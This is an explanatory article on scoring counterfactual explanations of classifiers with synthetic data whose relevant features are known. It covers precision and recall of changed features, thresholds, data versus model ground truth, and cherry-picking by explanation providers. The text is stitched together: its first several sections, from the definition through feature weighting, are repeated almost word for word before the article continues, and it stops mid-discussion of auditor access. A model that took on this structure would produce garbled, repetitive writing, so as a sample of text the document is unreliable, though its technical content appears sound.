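# Testing counterfactual explanations on synthetic data with known relevant features

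## What a counterfactual explanation is and how its changed features are scored

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a classifier would have to change for the classifier to produce a different output. A classifier is a program that takes a list of values, called features, and assigns the list to one of a fixed number of classes. In a bank's lending system, the features might be an applicant's income, age and number of open loans, and the classes "accept" and "refuse". In an image classifier, the features are usually pixel values, and the classes are names for what the picture contains. Engineers fit most modern classifiers to large collections of labelled examples, and the result tends to be too complex for anyone to tell from its inner workings why a particular applicant was refused. A counterfactual explanation doesn't describe those workings and gives only a change to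 the input that would have led to a different outcome.

Many methods exist for generating counterfactuals, but it is hard to tell whether a method changes the right features, because on real data nobody knows for certain which those are. One solution is to build artificial data or an artificial classifier, so that the experimenter knows the relevant features in advance and can count how many of the changed features are among them. This count depends on a few definitions, and small differences in them change the results considerably.

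### The smallest change that flips the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation lists the values that some variables had, and other values that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible. The idea comes from the philosophy of "if" statements, where David Lewis judged such a statement by the closest possible world in which its first half is true. Wachter and colleagues wanted the explanation to help a rejected applicant understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to do before applying again.

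Researchers call the changed input itself the counterfactual, and the class it should receive the target class. Write $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the counterfactual, $f$ for the classifier and $q$ for the target class. The usual search is then

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = q \ \text{ and } \ x' \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of inputs that could pass for real data. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give essentially this form for image classifiers. The version of 2017 has no realism condition. It minimises $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ now gives a numerical score and $y'$ is the score wanted. The trained classifier stays fixed while an ordinary optimiser adjusts the input, and $\lambda$ rises until the output comes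 close enough to $y'$.

For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

Their own experiment shows how much this choice affects which features change. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each student's predicted score to the average. One student, with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, had a predicted score slightly above average. With plain squared distance, and with race limited to its two real values, the search cut the grade-point average to 1.5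 and barely changed the exam score (38.4). When the distance accounted for how widely each feature varies, the search barely changed the grade-point average (3.0) and cut the exam score to 34.0. A score based on which features a method changes therefore also depends on the method's distance function.

There may also be more than one smallest change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with three on-off features that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. If only feature 1 is on, the output is 0, and switching on either feature 2 or feature 3 changes it to 1. Both counterfactuals are at a Hamming distance of 1 from the input, meaning that they differ from it in one feature. A method that returns either one is correct, even though it leaves another relevant feature unchanged.

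Evaluations of counterfactuals rely on four properties. Flip rate, which most papers call validity, is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision as intended. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the input. Sparsity is how few features it changes. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods, measures sparsity as the fraction of features modified. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. *CEL* estimates it by fitting a density model to the data and taking the log-likelihood the model assigns to the counterfactual.

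Furman and colleagues point out that studies define these metrics differently. Even the definition of the flip rate is inconsistent. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes it as the percentage of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class, but its formula counts every counterfactual whose class differs from the input's. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two classes. With ten classes, if a method tries to change the class to 0 but changes it to 6, the formula counts the result as a success even though it missed the target class.

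Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for single measures beyond checking validity, and adds that researchers often build a method around particular measures. The four measures are proxy metrics because computing them doesn't require knowing the relevant features. Tiny, meaningless changes can score well on several of them.

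### Adversarial examples and attribution maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The search that finds counterfactuals also finds adversarial examples, and Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, because a classifier must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. For example, an image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, since the search can turn a picture of a 3 into a similar-looking 9 that the classifier calls a 9.

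Freiesleben illustrates the contrast with a rejected loan applicant. The bank's system would accept her if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. It would also accept her if she claimed on the form to have two more pets than she has, but only this false claim would trick the bank.

On images, the search finds misclassified inputs much more often. Freiesleben argues that this happens because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the nearest point with a different class probably lies where the classifier had no training data and predicts poorly. The realism condition $x' \in \mathcal{M}$ is meant to prevent this. Bender and colleagues think it only partly succeeds, since a classifier's output can also have local irregularities among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change will find them.

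A feature-attribution map is a different kind of explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it as a vector with one importance score for each feature. A common way to compute a score is to remove or alter part of the input and measure how much the classifier's output changes. For the refused applicant, the map might give income a large score, open loans a smaller one and age a score near zero, but it would not contain the figure of £45,000. Stefanowski describes the difference this way: an attribution map explains why the classifier made its decision, while a counterfactual explains what would need to change.

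Attribution maps and counterfactuals therefore need different scoring. An attribution map scores every feature, so an experimenter can compare it with a list of true importances. A counterfactual gives new values for some features, so the natural check is whether those features were the ones that should have changed. A counterfactual can also be converted into an attribution map. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) do this in *ECINN*, a method for generating counterfactual images, by subtracting the input from the counterfactual and treating the size of the change at each pixel as its importance.

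### Which features ought to change

*ECINN* starts from the requirement that a counterfactual should change only the semantically relevant features. If the target class is "wearing makeup", then lips, eyes and perhaps cheeks may change, while hair and background should stay the same. Which features are relevant in a photograph is a matter of judgement, but in synthetic data the person who writes the generator decides which features are relevant.

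For two classes, $p$ and $q$, the relevant set $R$ contains the features whose distributions differ between the classes. These are the features that a counterfactual leading from $p$ to $q$ should change. The other features have the same distribution in both classes, so the counterfactual need not change them.

The set of relevant features depends on the pair of classes. Suppose a generator draws feature 1 from around 0 in class A and around 5 in classes B and C, and draws feature 2 from around 0 in A and B and around 5 in C. Only feature 1 is relevant from A to B, only feature 2 from B to C, and both from A to C. Using a single relevant set for all three classes would penalize a method for correctly leaving feature 2 unchanged from A to B. The *ECINN* method also depends on the pair of classes. It averages the classifier's internal representation over all training images of each class, takes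 the difference between the averages for $p$ and $q$, and moves the input along that difference. Backgrounds and orientations should cancel out in the averages.

Comparing features one at a time can give wrong results, as some well-known synthetic datasets show. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes one in which the label depends on the product of two bell-curve variables centred on zero. Each variable alone has the same distribution in both classes and only their combination differs, so comparing them separately would make both seem irrelevant. In another dataset, either features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 generate the label, depending on which of two clusters the first feature comes from. $R$ therefore varies from one input to the next, even within the same pair of classes.

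The opposite error is to include a spurious feature in $R$ when $R$ describes how the data were generated. A spurious feature differs between the classes in the training data only because it accompanies a feature that determines the label. Builders of synthetic data can avoid spurious features by drawing all features outside $R$ independently of the label, or they can add one deliberately to test its effect.

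### Precision, recall and correctness

Let $C$ be the changed set: the features whose values differ between $x$ and $x'$ by more than some stated threshold. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Precision is the share of the changed features that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant features that changed. Precision matters because people read a changed feature as a cause. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant whose counterfactual makes the needed changes but also switches her gender from female to male. If the model doesn't use gender, the switch doesn't affect the decision, but the applicant will reasonably conclude that she was denied the loan because she is a woman.

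Low recall is less serious, since a small change that flips the decision can leave relevant features untouched. But it means that an unchanged feature may still be relevant. In discussing discrimination, Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race had no effect.

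An invented case has ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The relevant set is {1, 2, 3}, and the threshold for counting a feature as changed is 0.05.

| Feature | Relevant | Size of change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.04 | no |
| 4 | no | 0 | no |
| 5 | no | 0.02 | no |
| 6 | no | 0 | no |
| 7 | no | 0.20 | yes |
| 8 | no | 0.10 | yes |
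| 9 | no | 0.03 | no |
| 10 | no | 0 | no |

The changed set is {1, 2, 7, 8}. Two of its four members are relevant, so precision is 1/2. Two of the three relevant features changed, so recall is 2/3.

How good this result is depends on how well random guessing would do. Changing features at random gives an average precision of $|R|/10$, or 0.3, however many features are changed. Changing four at random gives an average recall of 0.4. A random choice of four features does at least as well as this counterfactual one time in three, so a single result like this is weak evidence that a method works. With a hundred features and the same three relevant, chance precision would be 0.03, and a precision of 1/2 would be much stronger evidence.

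Precision and recall don't measure whether the counterfactual reached the target class. The flip rate counts the cases where the explained classifier assigns that class, $f(x') = q$. A counterfactual is correct if the rule $g$ that generated the data assigns it, $g(x') = q$. Suppose the rule assigns class $q$ whenever at least two of features 1 to 3 are high, and the counterfactual raised features 1 and 2 from low to high. The counterfactual is then correct, despite also making two unnecessary changes. If the rule instead requires all three features to be high, the same counterfactual is incorrect, but its precision and recall are unchanged. A method could even change only features 1, 2 and 3, but in the wrong direction, and score perfectly on both ratios with a counterfactual that still belongs to the old class.

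Checking correctness on real images requires a human judge, and Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no agreed label. A generating rule removes the need for a judge, at least for inputs that the generator could have produced.

### Choices that move the score

Lowering the threshold to 0.01 in the table expands the changed set to seven features, with precision 3/7 and recall 1. Raising it to 0.30 leaves only features 1 and 2, with precision 1 and recall 2/3. Real methods do produce very small changes. For one of the law students, the search with plain squared distance moved the exam score from 48.0 to 47.9. A strict count of features that differ, such as the Hamming distance, includes this as a change.

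How far a method moves an input past the decision boundary matters for the same reason. *ECINN* produces both "tipping-point" counterfactuals, which sit on the boundary, and "convincing" ones, which the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence. The convincing ones move further along the same direction inside the network, so they will generally have more pixels whose change exceeds any fixed threshold.

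One way to avoid a threshold is to weight each feature by the size of its change. In the table, the relevant features account for 1.14 of a total change of 1.49, so the weighted precision is 0.77, compared with 0.50 by count. Weighting can also reverse a ranking. A second method that changed features 1, 2 and 3 by 0.1 each and feature 7 by 0.9 would score higher than the first by count, with a precision of 0.75, but much lower by weight, with 0.3 out of 1.2, or 0.25. I don't think either version is the right one, because a large irrelevant change is more misleading than a small one, but many small ones also clutter an explanation. Weighting makes sense only if all the features share a scale.

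## What a counterfactual explanation is and how its changed features are scored

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a classifier would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. A classifier is a program that assigns a list of values, called features, to one of a fixed number of classes. In a bank's lending system, the features might be an applicant's income, age and number of open loans, and the classes "accept" and "refuse". In an image classifier, the features are usually pixel values, and the classes are names for what the picture contains. Engineers fit most modern classifiers to large collections of labelled examples, and the result tends to be too complex for anyone to read off why it refused a particular applicant. A counterfactual explanation gives only a change to the input that would have led to another outcome, without describing how the classifier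 works internally.

Researchers have published many methods for generating counterfactuals, but it is hard to tell whether a method changes the right features, because on real data nobody knows for certain which features are relevant. One remedy is to build artificial data, or an artificial classifier, with known relevant features and count how many of the changed features are among them. This count depends on a few definitions, and small differences in those definitions change the results considerably.

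### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation lists the values that some variables had, and other values that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the two sets of values differ as little as possible. The idea comes from the philosophy of "if" statements, where David Lewis judged such a statement by whether its second half is true in the closest possible world in which its first half is true. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help a rejected applicant understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to do before applying again.

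Researchers call the changed input itself the counterfactual, and the class it should receive the target class. Write $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the counterfactual, $f$ for the classifier and $q$ for the target class. The usual search is then

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = q \ \text{ and } \ x' \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of inputs that could pass for real data. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give essentially this form for image classifiers. The version of 2017 has no realism condition. It minimises $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $f$ now gives a numerical score and $y'$ is the desired score. The trained classifier stays fixed while an ordinary optimiser adjusts the input, and $\lambda$ rises until the output comes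 close enough to $y'$.

For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). Minimizing this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

Their own experiment shows how much the choice of distance function matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each student's predicted score to the average. One student, with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, had a predicted score slightly above average. With plain squared distance, and with race limited to its two real values, the search cut the grade-point average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score (38.4).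 When the distance accounted for how widely each feature varies, the search barely changed the grade-point average (3.0) and cut the exam score to 34.0. A score based on which features a method changes therefore also depends on the method's distance function.

The smallest change need not be unique either. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with three on-off features that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. When only feature 1 is on, the output is 0, and switching on either feature 2 or feature 3 changes it to 1. Both counterfactuals are at a Hamming distance of 1 from the input, meaning that each differs from it in one feature. A method that returns either of them has made no mistake, even though it leaves unchanged another feature that matters.

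Evaluations of counterfactuals rely on four properties. Flip rate, which most papers call validity, is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision as intended. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the input. Sparsity is how few features it changes. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods, measures sparsity as the fraction of features modified. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. *CEL* estimates it as the log-likelihood of the counterfactual under a density model fitted to the data.

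Furman and colleagues point out that studies define these metrics differently. Even the flip rate is defined inconsistently. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes it as the percentage of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class, but the paper's formula counts every counterfactual whose class differs from the input's. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two classes. With ten, a counterfactual whose class changes to 6 instead of the target 0 counts as a success under the formula but not under the description.

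Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for single measures beyond checking validity, and adds that researchers often design a method around particular measures. All four measures are proxy metrics because computing them doesn't require knowing the relevant features. Tiny, meaningless changes can score well on several of them.

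### Adversarial examples and attribution maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The search that finds counterfactuals also finds these, and Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees because an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly. For example, an image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one has no adversarial examples, but the search can still find a counterfactual by turning a picture of a 3 into a similar-looking 9 that the classifier calls a 9.

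In Freiesleben's example, a bank's system would accept a loan applicant if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. It would also accept her if she claimed on the form to have two more pets than she has, but only this second change would trick the bank.

On images, the search finds inputs that the classifier misclassifies much more often. Freiesleben attributes this to real images filling only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the nearest point with a different class probably lies where the classifier had no training data and is unreliable. The realism condition $x' \in \mathcal{M}$ is meant to prevent this. Bender and colleagues think it only partly succeeds, because a classifier's output can also have odd local bumps among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change may well exploit them.

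A feature-attribution map is a different kind of explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it as a vector with one importance score for each feature. A common way to calculate the score is to remove or alter part of the input and measure how much the classifier's output changes. For the refused applicant, such a map might give income a large score, open loans a smaller one and age a score near zero, but it would not contain the figure of £45,000. According to Stefanowski, an attribution map explains why the decision came out as it did, while a counterfactual explains what would need to change.

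Attribution maps and counterfactuals therefore need different scoring. An attribution map scores every feature, so an experimenter can compare it with a list of true importances. A counterfactual gives new values for some features, so the natural check is whether those are the features that should have changed. A counterfactual can also be converted into an attribution map. In *ECINN*, a method for generating counterfactual images, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) subtract the input from the counterfactual and use the size of the change at each pixel as that pixel's importance.

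### Which features ought to change

*ECINN* requires a counterfactual to change only the semantically relevant features. If the target class is "wearing makeup", the lips, eyes and perhaps cheeks may change, while the hair and background should stay the same. Deciding which features are relevant is a matter of judgement for photographs, but in synthetic data the person who writes the generator determines them.

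Some features have different distributions in two classes, $p$ and $q$, while the rest have the same distribution in both. A counterfactual that leads from $p$ to $q$ should change the features whose distributions differ, and these form the relevant set, $R$. There is no reason for it to change the others.

The set of relevant features depends on the pair of classes. Suppose a generator draws feature 1 from around 0 in class A and around 5 in classes B and C, and draws feature 2 from around 0 in A and B and around 5 in C. Only feature 1 is relevant when going from A to B, only feature 2 from B to C, and both from A to C. A score that used one relevant set for all three classes would penalize a method for correctly leaving feature 2 unchanged from A to B. The changes made by the *ECINN* method also depend on the pair of classes. It averages the classifier's internal representation over the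 training images of each class, takes the difference between the averages for $p$ and $q$, and moves the input along that difference. Backgrounds and orientations are expected to cancel out in the averages.

Comparing features one at a time can misidentify the relevant ones. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes an existing synthetic dataset in which the label depends on the product of two bell-curve variables centred on zero. Each variable alone has the same distribution in both classes, and only their joint distribution differs, so both would look irrelevant if compared separately. In another dataset, either features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 generate the label, depending on which of two clusters the first feature comes from. $R$ therefore varies from one input to the next, even within the same pair of classes.

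The opposite error is to include a spurious feature in $R$. Such a feature differs between the classes in the training data only because it accompanies a feature that determines the label, so it does not belong in $R$ when $R$ describes how the data were generated. Builders of synthetic data can avoid this by drawing all the features outside $R$ without regard to the label, or they can plant a spurious feature on purpose to study its effect.

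### Precision, recall and correctness

Let $C$ be the changed set: the features whose values differ between $x$ and $x'$ by more than some stated threshold. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Precision is the share of changed features that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that are changed. Precision matters because people read a changed feature as a cause. Freiesleben imagines a refused applicant who receives a counterfactual that switches her gender from female to male in addition to the changes it needs. Even if the model ignores gender, her gender will seem to her like a reason for the refusal.

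A low recall is less serious, because a small change can flip the decision while leaving relevant features unchanged. An unchanged feature may therefore still be relevant. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but we can't treat an unchanged race as evidence that it had no effect.

An invented case has ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Features 1, 2 and 3 are the relevant ones, and the threshold for counting a feature as changed is 0.05.

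| Feature | Relevant | Size of change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.04 | no |
| 4 | no | 0 | no |
| 5 | no | 0.02 | no |
| 6 | no | 0 | no |
| 7 | no | 0.20 | yes |
| 8 | no | 0.10 | yes |
| 9 | no | 0.03 | no |
| 10 | no | 0 | no |

The changed set is {1, 2, 7, 8}. Two of its four members are relevant, so precision is 1/2. Two of the three relevant features changed, so recall is 2/3.

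These scores are best judged against random guessing. Changing features at random gives an average precision of $|R|/10$, or 0.3, however many features are changed. Average recall is 0.4 if four are changed. A random choice of four features does at least as well as this counterfactual one time in three, so a single result like this is weak evidence for a method. With a hundred features and the same three relevant, chance precision would be 0.03, and a precision of 1/2 would be impressive.

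Precision and recall do not show whether the counterfactual reached the target class. The flip rate counts the cases where the explained classifier assigns the counterfactual to that class, $f(x') = q$. A counterfactual is correct if the rule $g$ that generated the data assigns it to that class, $g(x') = q$. Suppose the rule assigns class $q$ whenever at least two of features 1 to 3 are high, and the counterfactual raised features 1 and 2 from low to high. It is then correct, even though it also made two pointless changes. If the rule instead requires all three to be high, and feature 3 is still low, the same counterfactual is incorrect, but its precision and recall are unchanged. A counterfactual that changes only features 1, 2 and 3 scores perfectly on both ratios even if it changes them in the wrong direction and still belongs to the old class.

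On real images, a person usually has to judge correctness, and Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no agreed label. Synthetic data with a known generating rule doesn't need a human judge, at least for inputs the generator could have produced.

### Choices that move the score

Lowering the threshold in the table to 0.01 expands the changed set to seven features, with precision 3/7 and recall 1. Raising it to 0.30 leaves only features 1 and 2, with precision 1 and recall 2/3. Real methods can produce changes so small that it is unclear whether to count them. For one of the law students, the search with plain squared distance moved the exam score from 48.0 to 47.9, which a strict count of differing features, such as the Hamming distance, treats as a change.

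How far a method moves an input past the decision boundary matters for the same reason. *ECINN* produces "tipping-point" counterfactuals, which sit on the boundary, and "convincing" ones, which the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence. The convincing ones move further along the same direction inside the network, so they will generally have more pixels whose change exceeds any fixed threshold.

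Weighting each feature by the size of its change avoids the threshold. In the table, the relevant features account for 1.14 of a total change of 1.49, which gives a weighted precision of 0.77, compared with 0.50 by count. Weighting can also reverse a ranking. A second method that changes relevant features 1, 2 and 3 by 0.1 each and irrelevant feature 7 by 0.9 would score higher than the first method by count, with a precision of 3/4, but lower by weight, with 0.3 out of 1.2, or 0.25. Neither measure is clearly better, because a large irrelevant change misleads more than a small one, but many small ones clutter an explanation. Weighting also makes sense only if all the features share a scale.

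Precision can be averaged across explanations or computed on all their changes pooled together. Suppose a method changes one feature on one input, and it is relevant, and changes nine features on another input, of which one is relevant. Averaging the two precisions, which weights the explanations equally, gives 0.56. Pooling all ten changes gives 2/10, because it weights each explanation by the number of features it changes.

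Scoring also needs a rule for failed attempts. For example, if no features changed, precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Hvilshøj and colleagues compute every score except the flip rate on successful counterfactuals only. This is reasonable, but it will make a method that succeeds only on easy inputs look better than it should, so reports of precision should include the flip rate.

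### Two kinds of ground truth

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth, and a score means something different under each. The data ground truth, which we have used for $R$ so far, is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The model ground truth is the set of features that the trained classifier uses, whether or not they determine the label.

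The two coincide only if the classifier learned the intended rule. Training does not ensure this, because it adjusts the classifier to predict the right labels, and the classifier can do so using any feature that correlates with the label in the training data. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in controlled settings, notes that with synthetic data there is "no guarantee that the network will use the same features".

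Suppose that features 7 and 8 in the table were spuriously correlated with the label in the training data, and the classifier came to rely on features 1, 2, 7 and 8. The counterfactual still has precision 1/2 and recall 2/3 against the data ground truth, but both are 1 against the model ground truth. It changed exactly the features the classifier relies on, so its lower scores against the data ground truth are due to what the classifier learned.

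Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem, and gives a case in which nobody planted a spurious feature. One benchmark draws its data in clusters and marks some features as unimportant within each cluster. A neural network trained on such data separated one cluster from its neighbour using a feature that the benchmark had marked as unimportant there. An explanation that named this feature would have described the network correctly, but the benchmark would have counted it as wrong.

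A counterfactual meant to explain a classifier should be scored against the model ground truth. Bender and colleagues insist that when an image classifier relies on the background, a counterfactual must reveal that flaw, even if image quality suffers. Such a counterfactual changes the background but not the object, so it flips the classifier's prediction but is incorrect under the generating rule. If the change is small, it also meets Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. A high flip rate with low correctness can therefore mean that the method exploited a quirk of the classifier, or that it faithfully revealed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant features. Distinguishing the two requires a way to find out which features the classifier uses.

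Experimenters can read those features off a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) computes precision and recall this way, and explains that recall is below 1 because not every feature in a classifier affects every decision. However, Akhavan Rahnama says that success on a transparent classifier may not carry over to an opaque one.

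The alternative is to change the input and observe the output, but this can also mislead when features are tested one at a time. In the three-feature classifier of Ignatiev and colleagues, the output is 1 when all three features are on. It stays at 1 if either feature 2 or feature 3 is turned off alone, so one-at-a-time tests would give both an importance of zero, even though turning off both changes the output to 0. Redundancy has the same problem. *MCCE* (2021), a method for generating realistic counterfactuals, defines it as the number of changed features that can individually be returned to their old values without altering the predicted class. A counterfactual that had switched on features 2 and 3 together would have a redundancy of two, although only one of the two changes is unnecessary.

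## Why selected examples cannot rank methods

Many papers that introduce an explanation method report no precision, recall or other score. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collected 606 papers on explainable AI from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new method, and about one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. About one in five ran a test with users. The count covers every kind of explanation and stops in 2020, so it is only a rough guide to counterfactuals today. Some papers have relied on examples even when the relevant features were known. The paper that introduced FakeMNIST, an artificial set of digit images in which the corner determines the class, offered only pictures as evidence.

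A showcase example, an input printed beside its counterfactual, shows that a method worked once. It can't rank the method against others because authors choose which results to print, a single input has many valid counterfactuals, and different papers show different inputs, classifiers and target classes.

### Choosing which results to print

If a method produces a good counterfactual for only 1% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 images will still yield about 100 good ones, more than enough for a figure that shows eight. Eight hand-picked successes therefore look much the same whether the method works on 1% of inputs or 99%.

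Eight random draws are much more informative. A method with success rate $p$ succeeds on all eight with probability $p^8$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69.$$

If all eight succeed, a reader can be 95% confident that the success rate is above about 69% (a one-sided bound). The method that works on 20% of inputs would succeed on all eight about once in 390,000 attempts. But 69% is a weak guarantee, and raising the bound to 95% takes 59 successes in a row.

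Ranking two methods takes even more data. Suppose method A succeeds on eight of eight random inputs and method B on six of another eight. If the methods were equally good, two failures among the 16 inputs would both be B's 23% of the time. With A still succeeding on all eight, B would have to fail on four for this probability to drop below the conventional 5%. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90% requires about 200 random inputs per method, more than any figure in a paper has room for.

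An author who wants to illustrate how a method works will naturally pick a clear case, with no dishonesty involved. But choosing by eye also affects which kind of result gets printed. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that a viewer can't tell which by looking at it. They also cite a finding that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, closely resemble the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A viewer who sees the object's outline in a saliency map may take it for the reason behind the decision.

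If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful counterfactual changes the background, so it looks like a failure in a figure. An author who keeps only the pictures that look right will discard it in favour of one that changes the object. I expect this to matter most for classifiers that rely on spurious features, which are also the ones people most need explained.

### Many valid counterfactuals for one input

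Even when the input is fixed, someone can still choose which counterfactual explanation to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies providers of explanations, such as a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer. In its example, Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it by identifying as male, although he had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes and this one changes a single feature.

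Their definition starts from the set of explanations the provider could have reported for the input $x$, found by applying each explanation method under consideration to each model. A utility function $u$ scores each explanation, for instance by how few features it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties to give a strict ranking. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if $\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$, meaning that it is not top-ranked. When a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that starts the random generator) counts as a separate method. A provider who tries ten seeds and reports anything but the top-ranked result is therefore cherry-picking, whatever the motive, while one who runs a single method once, with one seed, is not, even if the result is poor.

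The stated utility is easy to change afterwards. Hinns and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job, whose loan application a model rejects. Five counterfactuals would each get her accepted:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by features changed | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
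| 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Candidate 1 is best by number of features changed, but it reveals that gender affects the decision. A provider who wants to hide this would rather report candidate 3, which is cherry-picking under the original utility. Suppose the provider claims to have minimised distance instead. Income and age are rescaled so that their ranges in the example run from 0 to 1, and a change of gender or job counts as 1. Candidate 1 is then at a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044$ from the applicant, and candidate 3 at $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$. Candidate 3 is now best, so reporting it no longer looks like cherry-picking.

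Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance", because the provider leaves out part of the procedure that produced the choice. Distance is a respectable criterion, and here it breaks a three-way tie. The provider can also choose the scaling. If the bank rescaled by the ranges among all its customers, and these were €200,000 for income and 50 years for age, candidate 1 would again be the nearest, with a distance of 1.0001 against 1.0002.

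Whether an outside auditor could catch this depends on the auditor's access, which Hinns and colleagues divide into three levels. With full procedural access, the auditor has the stated models, methods, utility, code and seeds. With partial access, some of these are missing, perhaps the seeds or the model. With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only the explanations.

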